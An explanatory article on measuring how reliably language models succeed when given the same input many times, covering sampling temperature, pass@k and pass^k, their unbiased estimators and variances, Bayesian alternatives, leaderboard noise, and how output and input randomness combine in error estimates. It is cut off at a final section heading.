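# Repeated-trial reliability of language-model outputs

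## Why a model can succeed and fail on the same input

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and in most products it picks each piece partly at random. The same model may therefore answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. A model's repeated-trial reliability is how dependably it succeeds when given the same task many times. A single attempt at each question cannot measure this, because one correct answer does not distinguish a question the model gets right nine times in ten from one it always gets right.

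### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Suppose a shop gives refunds for 30 days, a customer asks about an order that is 41 days old, and the reply so far reads "This order is". A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but assume the next one is either "outside" (the refund window), with probability 0.95, or "within", with probability 0.05. Over many samples, about one reply in twenty will continue with "within", even though nothing has malfunctioned.

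Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. A teaching series from the University of New Mexico describes it as a number that reshapes the distribution before sampling. The model first produces a raw score for each token; the software divides every score by the temperature and only then turns the scores into probabilities. With two candidates, this raises the odds between them to the power of one over the temperature. The odds of 19 to 1 in the refund example become 361 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and "within" drops from 5% to about 0.3%. At temperature 2 the odds shrink to about 4.4 to 1, and "within" turns up almost 19% of the time. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, which engineers call greedy decoding. (Even then, as Real Python notes, the output can vary a little from run to run.)

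Temperature changes the probabilities of the candidate tokens but never their order. In a three-candidate example from the database company Neo4j's glossary, the leading word has an 86.7% chance at temperature 0.5, 66.5% at 1 and 50.6% at 2, so it ranks first at all three settings. A low temperature therefore helps only when the most likely token is also the right one. If the model had given the wrong token, "within", a probability of 0.95, the reply would be wrong every time at temperature 0.

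Users of the newest models often cannot lower the temperature, so they cannot avoid some randomness in the output. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance on hard mathematical and reasoning tasks. From Gemini 3.6 Flash on, Google ignores the setting, and its future models will return an error if a user supplies it. Anthropic's interface rejects any value except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to Real Python. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature while its reasoning mode is on, according to LiteLLM's documentation page *gpt 6 astra*.

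### How one token can change the answer

Most of this randomness is harmless. The model may give similar probabilities to "company" and "company's", an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), and nothing later in the answer depends on which one it samples. Other tokens are forks, where the choice can change the rest of the answer. Once the model has written "within" in the refund reply, it generates the rest from text that includes that word, and the natural way to continue "This order is within the refund window" is to approve the refund.

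Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such forks in GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model. They generated one answer to a question, then went back to each token, replaced it with other likely tokens one at a time, and let the model finish the text many times from each replacement. A token is a fork if changing it shifts the final answers. Their introductory example is a question about the current British head of state. The model names Queen Elizabeth if it has written "The current year is 2021" and King Charles if it has written "2024" instead.

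In one case, Bigelow and colleagues traced a model's greedy output, which takes the likeliest token at every step, on a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The right answer was the actress Robin Tunney, and she was the most common final answer when the model restarted from any point before the 34th token. When it restarted from that token or later, it nearly always answered Mia Sara, which is wrong. Greedy decoding therefore gave a wrong answer to a question on which sampling would have produced the right answer more often than any other.

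*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) has similar examples from a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems. In one, the model's top choice after "There are 4 friends" is a comma, and the solution that follows leaves out the birthday host. The model ranked a better word, "invited", second or third. When the researchers damped an internal signal that favours common tokens, "invited" became the top choice and the solution counted everyone. These three examples are hand-picked, and both this model and GPT-3.5 are weak by current standards. It is harder to say how often a frontier model's answer depends on one token, because a model that reasons at length has more chances to correct a mistake.

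### Trials, and a success probability for each input

An input, or task, is one fixed question or job together with its starting conditions. For a chatbot, the input is the exact prompt. For an agent, which is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, the input also includes the initial state of the files or databases it will work on. A trial, or run, is one complete attempt by a model at one input. A check then marks the trial as a success or failure.

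The basic quantity is the per-input success probability, p, which is the chance that a single trial on a given input succeeds. In the refund example, p is 0.95 if that one token alone determines whether the trial succeeds. Because p depends on the model, its settings and the input, changing the temperature also changes p. Nobody can observe p directly. A single trial yields only a pass or a fail, so it takes repeated trials to tell whether a pass came from a p of 0.99 or a p of 0.5.

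The success probability p varies widely between inputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Measured values can differ much more. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three short programming problems on which the paper's model, Codex, had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

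The usual headline score, pass@1, is the average success rate of single trials over a set of inputs. For those three problems it would be about 36%, which is not close to the actual success rate on any of them. An average also doesn't show how the failures are spread across inputs. A model that always solves half its inputs and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that has an even chance on every input. Users can learn which tasks to give the first model, but they can't avoid the second model's failures this way.

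### Two questions about repeated trials

Two measures describe a model's results over k trials on the same input. Pass@k is the chance that at least one trial succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over inputs. The two are equal when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall.

Pass@k is the right measure for code that tests can check. If a programmer has a good test suite, the model can write a hundred versions of a function and the tests can filter out the broken ones, so ninety-nine failures waste only computing time. The measure was developed for such code. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 for programs translated from pseudocode, and Chen and colleagues at OpenAI made it the main score for Codex. They tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems they wrote by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each.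 Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, and produced at least one working program for 70.2% with 100 samples each.

Randomness helps when a model gets many attempts at a problem, because a more varied batch is more likely to contain one good program. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. But the gain depends on having a verifier, a check that can tell which attempt worked. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to select from 100 samples. When they instead selected the sample with the highest average token probability, it solved only 44.5%.

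When an agent issues refunds, its mistakes reach the customer. If it refuses a valid refund or pays out one that the policy forbids, it doesn't help that another run would have got it right. The shop wants to know how likely the agent is to handle the same request correctly every time, which is what pass^k measures. If p is 0.95, the chance that ten customers with the identical request all get the correct treatment is about 60%. The chance that at least one of them does is too close to 100% to be informative.

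In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where they argued an agent has to be reliable across very many conversations. They kept pass@k for work like coding, where the aim is to discover a solution. Their benchmark has an agent handle customer service for an invented shop or airline, with a policy to follow and tools that read and change a database, while another language model plays the customer. A trial succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. Reruns of a task used the same database and customer instructions, so only the sampled messages differed. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at 1, so much of the variation presumably came from the customer's phrasing. On the shop's tasks, the best agent they tested passed about 61% on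 a single trial but only about a quarter on all eight of eight trials.

Some engineers would stop using pass@k almost entirely. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026), who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, points out that a twenty-sided die with one winning face has a pass@100 of 99.4%, although it wins only 5% of the time. People who use an agent ten times and see it work once conclude that it is junk. Brooker still accepts the measure where tasks are simple, the checks are dependable and no human is waiting, which is roughly true for the programmer with the test suite. Anthropic's advice is milder. It recommends choosing the measure to suit the product, with pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that people need to be consistent.

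Pass^k describes repeated trials of one input, but it is easy to misread as the chance of success across k different inputs. Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, computes a pass^3 of 34.3% for a flight-rebooking agent with a 70% success rate and treats this as the chance that the agent handles three consecutive rebooking requests. That holds only if the three requests are equally hard for the agent, and requests from three different travellers are usually different inputs.

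### Same words, same verdict, right answer

People call a model "consistent" in three different senses. They may mean that it gives the same words each time, which matters to someone debugging software but is a poor guide to quality, because two programs can share almost no code and both pass every test. They may mean that it gives the same verdict each time, whatever the wording, as when every reply refuses a refund but some are curt and others kind. Or they may mean that it is right each time, which is what pass^k measures. On a question with one correct answer, a model that is right every time must also give the same verdict every time, but a consistent verdict can still be wrong. If a model wrongly tells every customer that a 41-day-old order qualifies for a refund, its verdict is consistent but its pass^k on that input is zero.

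In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer whose meaning the model repeats in every random sample in a batch. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on trivia and science questions, drawing 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

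Asking a model the same question several times and distrusting the answer if the replies disagree doesn't catch self-consistent errors, which the model repeats each time. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama3.1-8b on the science questions, it scored 0.88 on errors that vary and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A different model provides a better check. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

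Those models did not use long reasoning. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that reasoning made two Qwen3 models more likely to repeat the same wrong answer to a problem. Their reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. Reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model.

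When the model was wrong, it was more likely to repeat the same wrong answer with reasoning than without. Part of this difference could arise because the reasoning mode fails on fewer problems, and those may be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. But the difference held in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. (A tenth comparison had too few such problems to count.) Reasoning still made the model wrong less often overall, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell by a factor of about 2.7.

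"Self-consistency" has another meaning in some papers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) uses it for agreement between a model's output and the same model's later judgement of that output. For example, a model writes an example of a concept and then judges whether the example is valid. This measure does not involve repeated trials. Across ten models, those with higher self-consistency also reproduced more physician-confirmed clinical errors, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores. The sample is small and the result is a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as evidence that the work is correct.

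## The mathematics of pass@k and pass^k

### One input

Both measures can be calculated from p, the probability that a model succeeds on a given input in a single run. Suppose the model runs k times on that input and the runs are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, which is p^k. A single run fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

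With p = 0.5 and k = 8, pass^k is 0.4% and pass@k is 99.6%. With p = 0.9, pass^8 is 43%. To have a 90% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight, a model needs a p of about 0.987. The chance of at least one failure in k runs is roughly k times the chance of failure in one run, as long as that product is small. A model that fails once in a thousand runs will therefore fail at least once in eight runs about 0.8% of the time.

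### Why unequal inputs change the curve

On a whole benchmark, pass^k is the average of p^k over the inputs. It equals the pass@1 score raised to the power k only if p is the same on every input. If p varies, raising the pass@1 score to the power k underestimates pass^k.

For k = 2, the average of p² minus the square of the average p is the variance of p, which can't be negative. For larger k, call the average success probability m and draw the tangent to the curve p^k at p = m. The curve bends upward, so it never falls below this line:

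p^k ≥ m^k + k·m^(k−1)·(p − m)

Averaging both sides over the inputs removes the last term, because the differences p − m average to zero. The average of p^k is therefore at least m^k, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. For k of 2 or more, the curve touches the line only at p = m, so equality holds only if every input has the same p. The inequality reverses for pass@k, because 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downward. A model whose p varies across inputs therefore has a higher pass^k and a lower pass@k than a model with the same pass@1 and an equal p on every input.

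The effect can be very large. All three models in this table have a pass@1 of 80%:

| Success probabilities | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass^16 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every input | 64% | 41% | 16.8% | 2.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 on half the inputs, 0.6 on the other half | 68% | 56% | 50.8% | 50.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1 on 80% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

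The middle row shows why a pass^k curve levels off. As k grows, p^k shrinks toward zero on every input where p is below 1 and stays at 1 where p is 1. The curve therefore flattens at the share of benchmark inputs with p = 1. Pass@k levels off too, at the share of inputs where p is above zero.

How quickly pass^k falls as k grows depends on how p varies across inputs, which popular accounts often miss. SoftwareSeni's *How to Measure AI Reliability in Production* reports that pass^k collapses toward zero by k = 10. That is about right for a single input with p = 0.7, where the chance of ten successes in a row is 2.8%, but it is wrong for a benchmark on which the model always solves half the tasks, because pass^k then never falls below 50%. A flat curve also doesn't prove that any input has a p of exactly 1. An input with p = 0.999 has a 99.2% chance of succeeding on every trial at k = 8 but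 only a 37% chance at k = 1,000, so a curve that stops at k = 8 is not enough to distinguish it from an input with p = 1.

Real agents are clearly not like the top row. If the best agent in τ-bench had had the same p of about 0.61 on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured about a quarter. The difference is starker in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which ran 19 models five times on each of 467 long tasks involving software interfaces. Its frontier models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points between pass^1 and pass^5. No model's pass@5 exceeded 92.3%, so no model's pass@1 did either, and a model with p = 0.92 on every task would have lost 26 points. The frontier models must have been nearly certain to succeed on some tasks and nearly certain to fail on others.

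### Estimating both measures from n trials

To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs the model n times on each input and counts the successes, c. The standard estimates are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and zero if b is larger than a. The evaluator needs at least k trials. The pass@k formula comes from Chen and colleagues, and the pass^k formula from Yao and colleagues.

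These formulas give unbiased estimates, meaning that if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. For any k of the n trials, chosen before looking at the results, the chance that all of them succeed is p^k. Scoring this group 1 if they all succeed and 0 otherwise therefore gives a very crude estimate that is right on average. The average score across all C(n, k) such groups is also right on average, and because C(c, k) of the groups contain only successes, that average is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the pass^k formula. The pass@k formula comes from subtracting the share of groups that contain only failures from 1.

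Suppose two of three trials succeed and k is 2. One of the three possible pairs of trials contains both successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is one third.

The obvious alternative is to plug the observed success rate into the formula for one input, which gives (c/n)^k, or 4/9 in the same example. Schmid's tutorial, the source of the flight-rebooking example, gives this as the formula for pass^k. As Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, the plug-in estimate is the average score over groups drawn with replacement, so the same successful trial can appear in a group twice. A group that repeats a trial needs fewer separate successes, so the estimate is too high on average whenever k is above 1 and p is strictly between 0 and 1. For k = 2, the excess is exactly p(1 − p)/n.

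*Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025) points out that the error has the opposite sign for pass@k, where the plug-in estimate is too low. With one success in ten trials, the unbiased estimate of pass@8 is 80%, while the plug-in estimate is 57%.

Both formulas also assume that the n trials are separate attempts at the task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows what happens when code counts unit tests as trials instead. One hypothetical agent makes a single submission that passes 4 of 10 tests, and another makes a single submission that passes 2 of 5. The misused formula gives them a pass@5 of 97.6% and 100%, although neither has produced a working program and pass@5 can't be estimated from one attempt each.

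An evaluator should apply the formula to each input and then average the results, as Milletarì and Kundu advise. Pooling the successes from all inputs first repeats the error of raising the average success rate to the power k.

### Eight successes in ten

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single experiment. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AgentWorld*, a PayPal framework for testing agents on simulated users with different personalities. Their example agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. There are 45 possible groups of eight trials, and only one consists entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. They interpret this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience.

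But if the agent's true success probability is 0.8, the chance of eight successes in a row is 16.8%, more than seven times as high. The arithmetic in *AgentWorld* is correct. The mistake is to treat a single estimate as if it were the probability itself. The next table lists what ten trials can produce when p really is 0.8:

| Successes in 10 trials | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate |
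|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over many experiments | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimate is right on average only because occasional estimates of 100% offset the many near zero. The plug-in estimate is exactly right at 8 successes, since 8/10 equals the true p, but on average it is 12 points too high. Neither estimate is much use for judging one input from ten trials.

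The same problem affects the reruns that Agarwal and colleagues report for a real customer-support agent. They ran each combination of task and simulated personality 16 times. On the task of checking whether a customer is eligible for a refund, single-trial success rates ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, and pass^8 estimates ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. The low end of each range corresponds to 14 successes and the high end to 15, so one more success more than doubled the pass^8 estimate. A sixteenth success would have doubled it again, to 1. A difference of one success is weak evidence that the agent is twice as reliable with one personality as with another.

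### The size of the error

Milletarì and Kundu give the exact sampling variance of the unbiased pass^k estimate on one input, meaning how much it would vary between repetitions of the whole n-trial experiment:

variance = Σ w(r) · (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k

w(r) = C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)

The formula comes from comparing two groups of k trials chosen at random, where w(r) is the probability that the groups share exactly r trials. Two such groups contain 2k − r different trials, so the probability that all of them succeed is p^(2k − r). If the groups shared no trials, it would be p^(2k). The difference is the covariance between the two groups' scores, and the sum averages this covariance over all possible overlaps. For k = 1, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n.

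Estimates are very unstable when k is close to n because the groups of k trials overlap heavily. Ten trials contain 45 possible groups of eight, but any two of these share at least six trials, so all 45 contain little more information than one. When k equals n, there is only one group, and the estimate can only be 0 or 100%. For p = 0.8 and k = 8, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points with 10 trials, 18 with 20 and 11 with 40.

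These figures are for one input, and averaging over many inputs gives a much more precise estimate. If a benchmark had 100 inputs that all had p = 0.8, ten trials on each would estimate its pass^8 with a standard deviation of about 3 points. So a benchmark-level pass^8 can be fairly precise even when the estimates for individual tasks are nearly useless. That precision applies only to those 100 inputs, and generalizing to other inputs would add more uncertainty.

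Since the true p is unknown, an evaluator has to put the observed rate c/n into the variance formula. This fails when c/n is 0 or 1. After ten successes in ten trials, for example, the estimated standard error is zero, although a model with p = 0.9 would get the same result about a third of the time.

The variance of the pass@k estimate comes from the same formula with 1 − p in place of p, so the largest variance over all values of p is the same for both measures. Advice about pass@k is therefore useful for pass^k too. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of language models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, reports worst-case margins of error of 2 percentage points or less for its pass@k scores on MBPP, a set of 974 short programming problems. It concludes that 2k to 4k trials per problem are enough. That seems reasonable for a benchmark of this size, but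 for pass^8 the rule gives only 16 to 32 trials per task, and even 40 trials leave a wide margin of error in the estimate for a single task.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis starts with a distribution of plausible values for p, the prior, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After c successes in n trials, the mean of the updated distribution is (c + 1)/(n + 2). For 8 successes in 10 trials, the mean is 0.75, and p lies between about 0.48 and 0.94 with 95% probability. Raising these limits to the eighth power gives a range of 0.3% to 61% for pass^8. This range describes the evidence much better than either single estimate, 2.2% or 16.8%.

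Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with this kind of analysis, applied to the average success probability over a benchmark. Their method gives an estimate and its uncertainty in closed form. It also handles partial credit, by using a prior over several grades of answer instead of just right and wrong. They advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. With a uniform prior and the same number of trials on every question, their method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so its benefit in that case is the uncertainty estimate.

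One simulation used artificial models made of biased coins, with known success probabilities on 30 questions. Two of these models had average success probabilities of 60.8% and 62.1%. Even with 80 trials per question, the analysis ranked them correctly only 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 199 trials per question.

The uniform prior is convenient but poorly suited to pass^k. After ten successes in ten trials, it gives a posterior mean of 58% for pass^8. If the model never fails on most of the benchmark's tasks, 58% is far too low for those tasks. Learning the prior from the data avoids this problem. If most tasks in a benchmark are either always solved or never solved, then ten successes in ten trials on a new task is good evidence that p is close to 1.

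*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such a hierarchical model for error bars on a benchmark's pass@k, and its authors were unsure how to build a matching interval by conventional methods. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) uses a hierarchical model to estimate pass@k from few samples per task.

Pooling also makes it possible to estimate pass^k for k larger than n, which the unbiased formula can't do, but the estimate then depends on an assumption. Ten trials per input give direct information only about the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^10. Two benchmarks could have the same ten averages but different values of pass^100.

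### Whether pass^k rankings are real

Sorting a leaderboard by pass^k produces a ranking even if the models are equally good. *APIFlow-Bench* checked whether its ranking could be due to chance by simulating 19 models with identical true pass^5 scores on its 467 tasks. The best and worst simulated models differed by about 7 points by luck alone. The real models were much further apart, so the ranking as a whole is not noise. The noise is somewhat larger than 7 points, because groups of tasks share a simulated setting and tend to succeed or fail together. This test compares only the top of the table with the bottom, so it doesn't show that any two adjacent models differ.

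Agents next to each other on a leaderboard often can't be told apart statistically, even on average scores, which are easier to estimate. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a LessWrong post, examined an agent leaderboard with 89 tasks and at least five tries at each. In 24 of 25 adjacent pairs, the gap was no larger than noise. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) therefore sorts agents into tiers instead of ranks. An agent starts a new tier only if it is significantly worse than the leader of the tier above, with a correction that keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%. Gaps also have to exceed the verifier's errors, according to the same paper, since some checks accept wrong solutions or reject right ones.

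Pass^k spreads models out more than average accuracy does, which can make a ranking look more decisive than it is. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.85 adds 5 points to the success rate and 10 points to pass^8. But with ten trials on one input, the standard deviation of the estimate more than doubles, from about 13 points for the success rate to about 30 for pass^8.

Hariri and colleagues compared how quickly rankings by different measures stabilize, using real models on four mathematics competitions with up to 80 trials per question. Rankings by average accuracy stabilized fastest, and those by pass@k and pass^k took longer. However, the target was the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 trials, which weakens the result as evidence against pass^k. A measure of something else will approach that ranking more slowly and may never match it. For example, a model with p = 0.85 on every input scores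 higher than the all-or-nothing model from the first table on pass@1 (85% against 80%) but lower on pass^8 (27% against 80%), and more trials would not make those two rankings agree.

In practice, different ranking methods may agree fairly often. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 ranking methods, including pass^k, to 20 models with 80 trials per question on the same competitions. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement with the ranking by average accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.95 on average. Between 19 and 34 of the methods, depending on the competition, gave exactly the same order. Hariri and colleagues acknowledge that no universal standard determines which ranking is correct. The models, the smallest of which had 1.2 billion parameters, also differed widely in ability, which makes it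 easier for methods to agree.

The large differences in pass^k between strong and weak models are real, but most differences between models ranked next to each other are probably unproven. Researchers are still working out the statistics. Milletarì and Kundu cite an anonymous manuscript on this question, *Are agent reliability rankings real?*, submitted to a 2027 conference.

### Which number to report

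Brooker also calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and points out that almost anything will look good at some fairly low k. An agent that succeeds one time in five reaches a pass@k of 91% at k = 11. Whoever publishes the score also chooses k, so they can choose a value that makes the result look good.

This is a good objection, but it applies equally to pass^k, which falls exponentially as k increases. An agent with p = 0.99 on every task has a pass^8 of 92% and a pass^100 of 37%, so the choice of k can make the same agent look reliable or unreliable. Brooker prefers pass^k for work with many steps that must all succeed. However, those steps are different inputs, and pass^k measures repeated trials of the same input, so it has to be measured by repeating the whole job.

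Wall defends pass@k in *I have Opinions on Pass@K*, a post for the developer-tools company Runloop, arguing that pass@10 and pass@100 are closer to how developers work than a single attempt is. This argument is convincing only where a verifier can pick out the good attempt, as the tests did for Codex.

Pass@k can be a sensible training target on hard problems even if it misleadingly describes the finished product. Reinforcement learning commonly samples several attempts at each problem and rewards each one separately, which improves pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, argue that this favours safe answers over varied ones and limits what the model discovers on harder problems. They developed a way to train for pass@k directly.

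*APIFlow-Bench* points out that retries have a downside when an agent can change the systems it is connected to. The choice of measure can then change which model looks best. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had the highest pass@5 of all 19 models, but its drop from pass^1 to pass^5 was near the middle of the group. It might be a reasonable choice when a good verifier is available and retries are harmless, but perhaps not for a payment system.

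Some products determine k. The relevant number is pass@5 for a coding tool that writes five patches and runs the tests on each, and pass^7 for a nightly job that has to work every day of the week. Customer service has no such natural k. Over a million identical requests, the chance of a perfect record, p^1,000,000, is practically zero whether an agent fails once in a hundred requests or once in ten thousand, so the failure rate on each kind of request is more useful. It is also better to publish the whole curve of results against k than one point on it, because the curve's shape shows whether failures are concentrated on a few inputs or spread over all of them.

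Yao and colleagues kept the average success rate as their main score for comparing agents. Hariri and colleagues would also report the average, with an interval, instead of pass@k. They objected to pass@k partly because its variance had no closed form, but the formula above provides one. Even an exact average can't distinguish the three models in the first table.

Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together, each with its uncertainty, and their own data support this. They compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, on about 500 business tasks in five areas. Training raised the average success rate in every area, by 4 to 15 percentage points. At k = 5 and k = 20, the difference in pass@k was too small to distinguish from zero, while the estimates of pass^k rose more clearly. Reporting only pass@20 would therefore have suggested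 that training achieved almost nothing. Training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes, and added few new ones.

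## How output randomness and input randomness combine in a failure estimate

Pass@1 and pass^k describe how a model performs on the inputs in a benchmark. A shop that wants to know how often its refund agent will fail next month needs an estimate for requests that nobody has tested. That estimate can be wrong because the agent's outputs vary from trial to trial, and because the tested requests may have been easier or harder than usual. Running many different inputs once each captures both kinds of randomness. Running a few inputs many times gives a precise failure rate for those inputs but a poor estimate for other inputs.

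### Drawing an input, then an output

Milletarì and Kundu treat a trial as two random draws. The first draw selects an input from the population of possible inputs, each of which has its own success probability p. The model then generates an output, which succeeds with probability p. For most benchmarks this population is an idealization, since their designers usually pick tasks deliberately.

Let m be the average of p over the population, which is also the chance of success on a randomly drawn input. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task, which makes up three quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on another, which makes up the rest. For this agent, m = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

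If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the score of a single trial has variance m(1 − m). This splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Here E means the average over inputs. The within-input variance, E[p(1 − p)], comes from randomness in the output and equals m − E[p²]. The between-input variance, Var(p), comes from the choice of input and equals E[p²] − m². Their sum is m − m², or m(1 − m). In the two-task example, the two variances are 0.16 and 0.0675, which add up to 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275.

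The total variance depends only on the average score m, so two tests with the same average have the same total variance, even if it splits differently between output and input randomness. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of research at the US standards agency, gives an example. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to another.

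Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 fresh inputs and runs each one once. Every trial succeeds with probability m, independently of the others, so the number of failures follows the same binomial distribution whether or not the model's success on a given input would vary between runs. The standard error of the average score is the square root of m(1 − m)/1,000. This already includes output randomness, so adding a separate term for it would count it twice.

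### More inputs or more repeats

With M inputs and N trials on each, the variance of the average score is

(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M

The average of N trials on one input varies around that input's failure probability p with variance p(1 − p)/N, and p varies across inputs around its mean m with variance Var(p). Averaging over M independently drawn inputs divides the sum of these two variances by M. More trials per input therefore reduce only the variance from output randomness, while more inputs reduce both.

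Take a budget of 1,000 trials, with m = 0.9 and Var(p) = 0.05, which leaves 0.04 for E[p(1 − p)]. The table gives standard errors in percentage points:

| Inputs | Trials on each | Standard error for the whole population | Standard error for the tested inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.1 | 0.63 |

Running 100 inputs once each would give a standard error of 3.0 points. Using the other 900 trials to repeat those inputs would lower it to 2.3, and even unlimited repeats would not bring it below 2.2. Using the 900 trials on new inputs instead would lower it to 0.95.

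An evaluator can easily miss this by treating all the trials as if they came from separate inputs. That calculation gives 0.95 points for every row of the table. Milletarì and Kundu simulated the mistake with 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, drawing the tasks' success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. Both methods gave an average score of 48.25%, but pooling the 400 runs gave a standard error of 0.025, just over a third of the correct 0.073. The pooled figure kept shrinking as they added runs, although the runs still covered only the same 20 tasks.

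How much repeats help depends on how the variance splits between outputs and inputs, which evaluators have to measure. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Most of the variance therefore came from the choice of problems. Compared with a single run of each problem, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most erratic model's by 23%. These results come from one benchmark at a fairly low temperature, 0.3. Repeats would help more on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty.

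*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar result on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score. Making each call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for new questions first, then for varied prompts once the questions ran out.

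Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against saving compute by lowering the temperature to remove output randomness. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The output part of the variance is 1/6 and the input part is 1/12. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every p above one half becomes 1 and every p below it becomes 0. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it is now input variance, which repeats can't reduce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, similarly found that on a code-reasoning benchmark output randomness dominated at temperature 0.8 and input randomness at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A lower temperature can also change m, in which case the evaluator is measuring a different system from the one people will use.

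### When repeats are worth the cost

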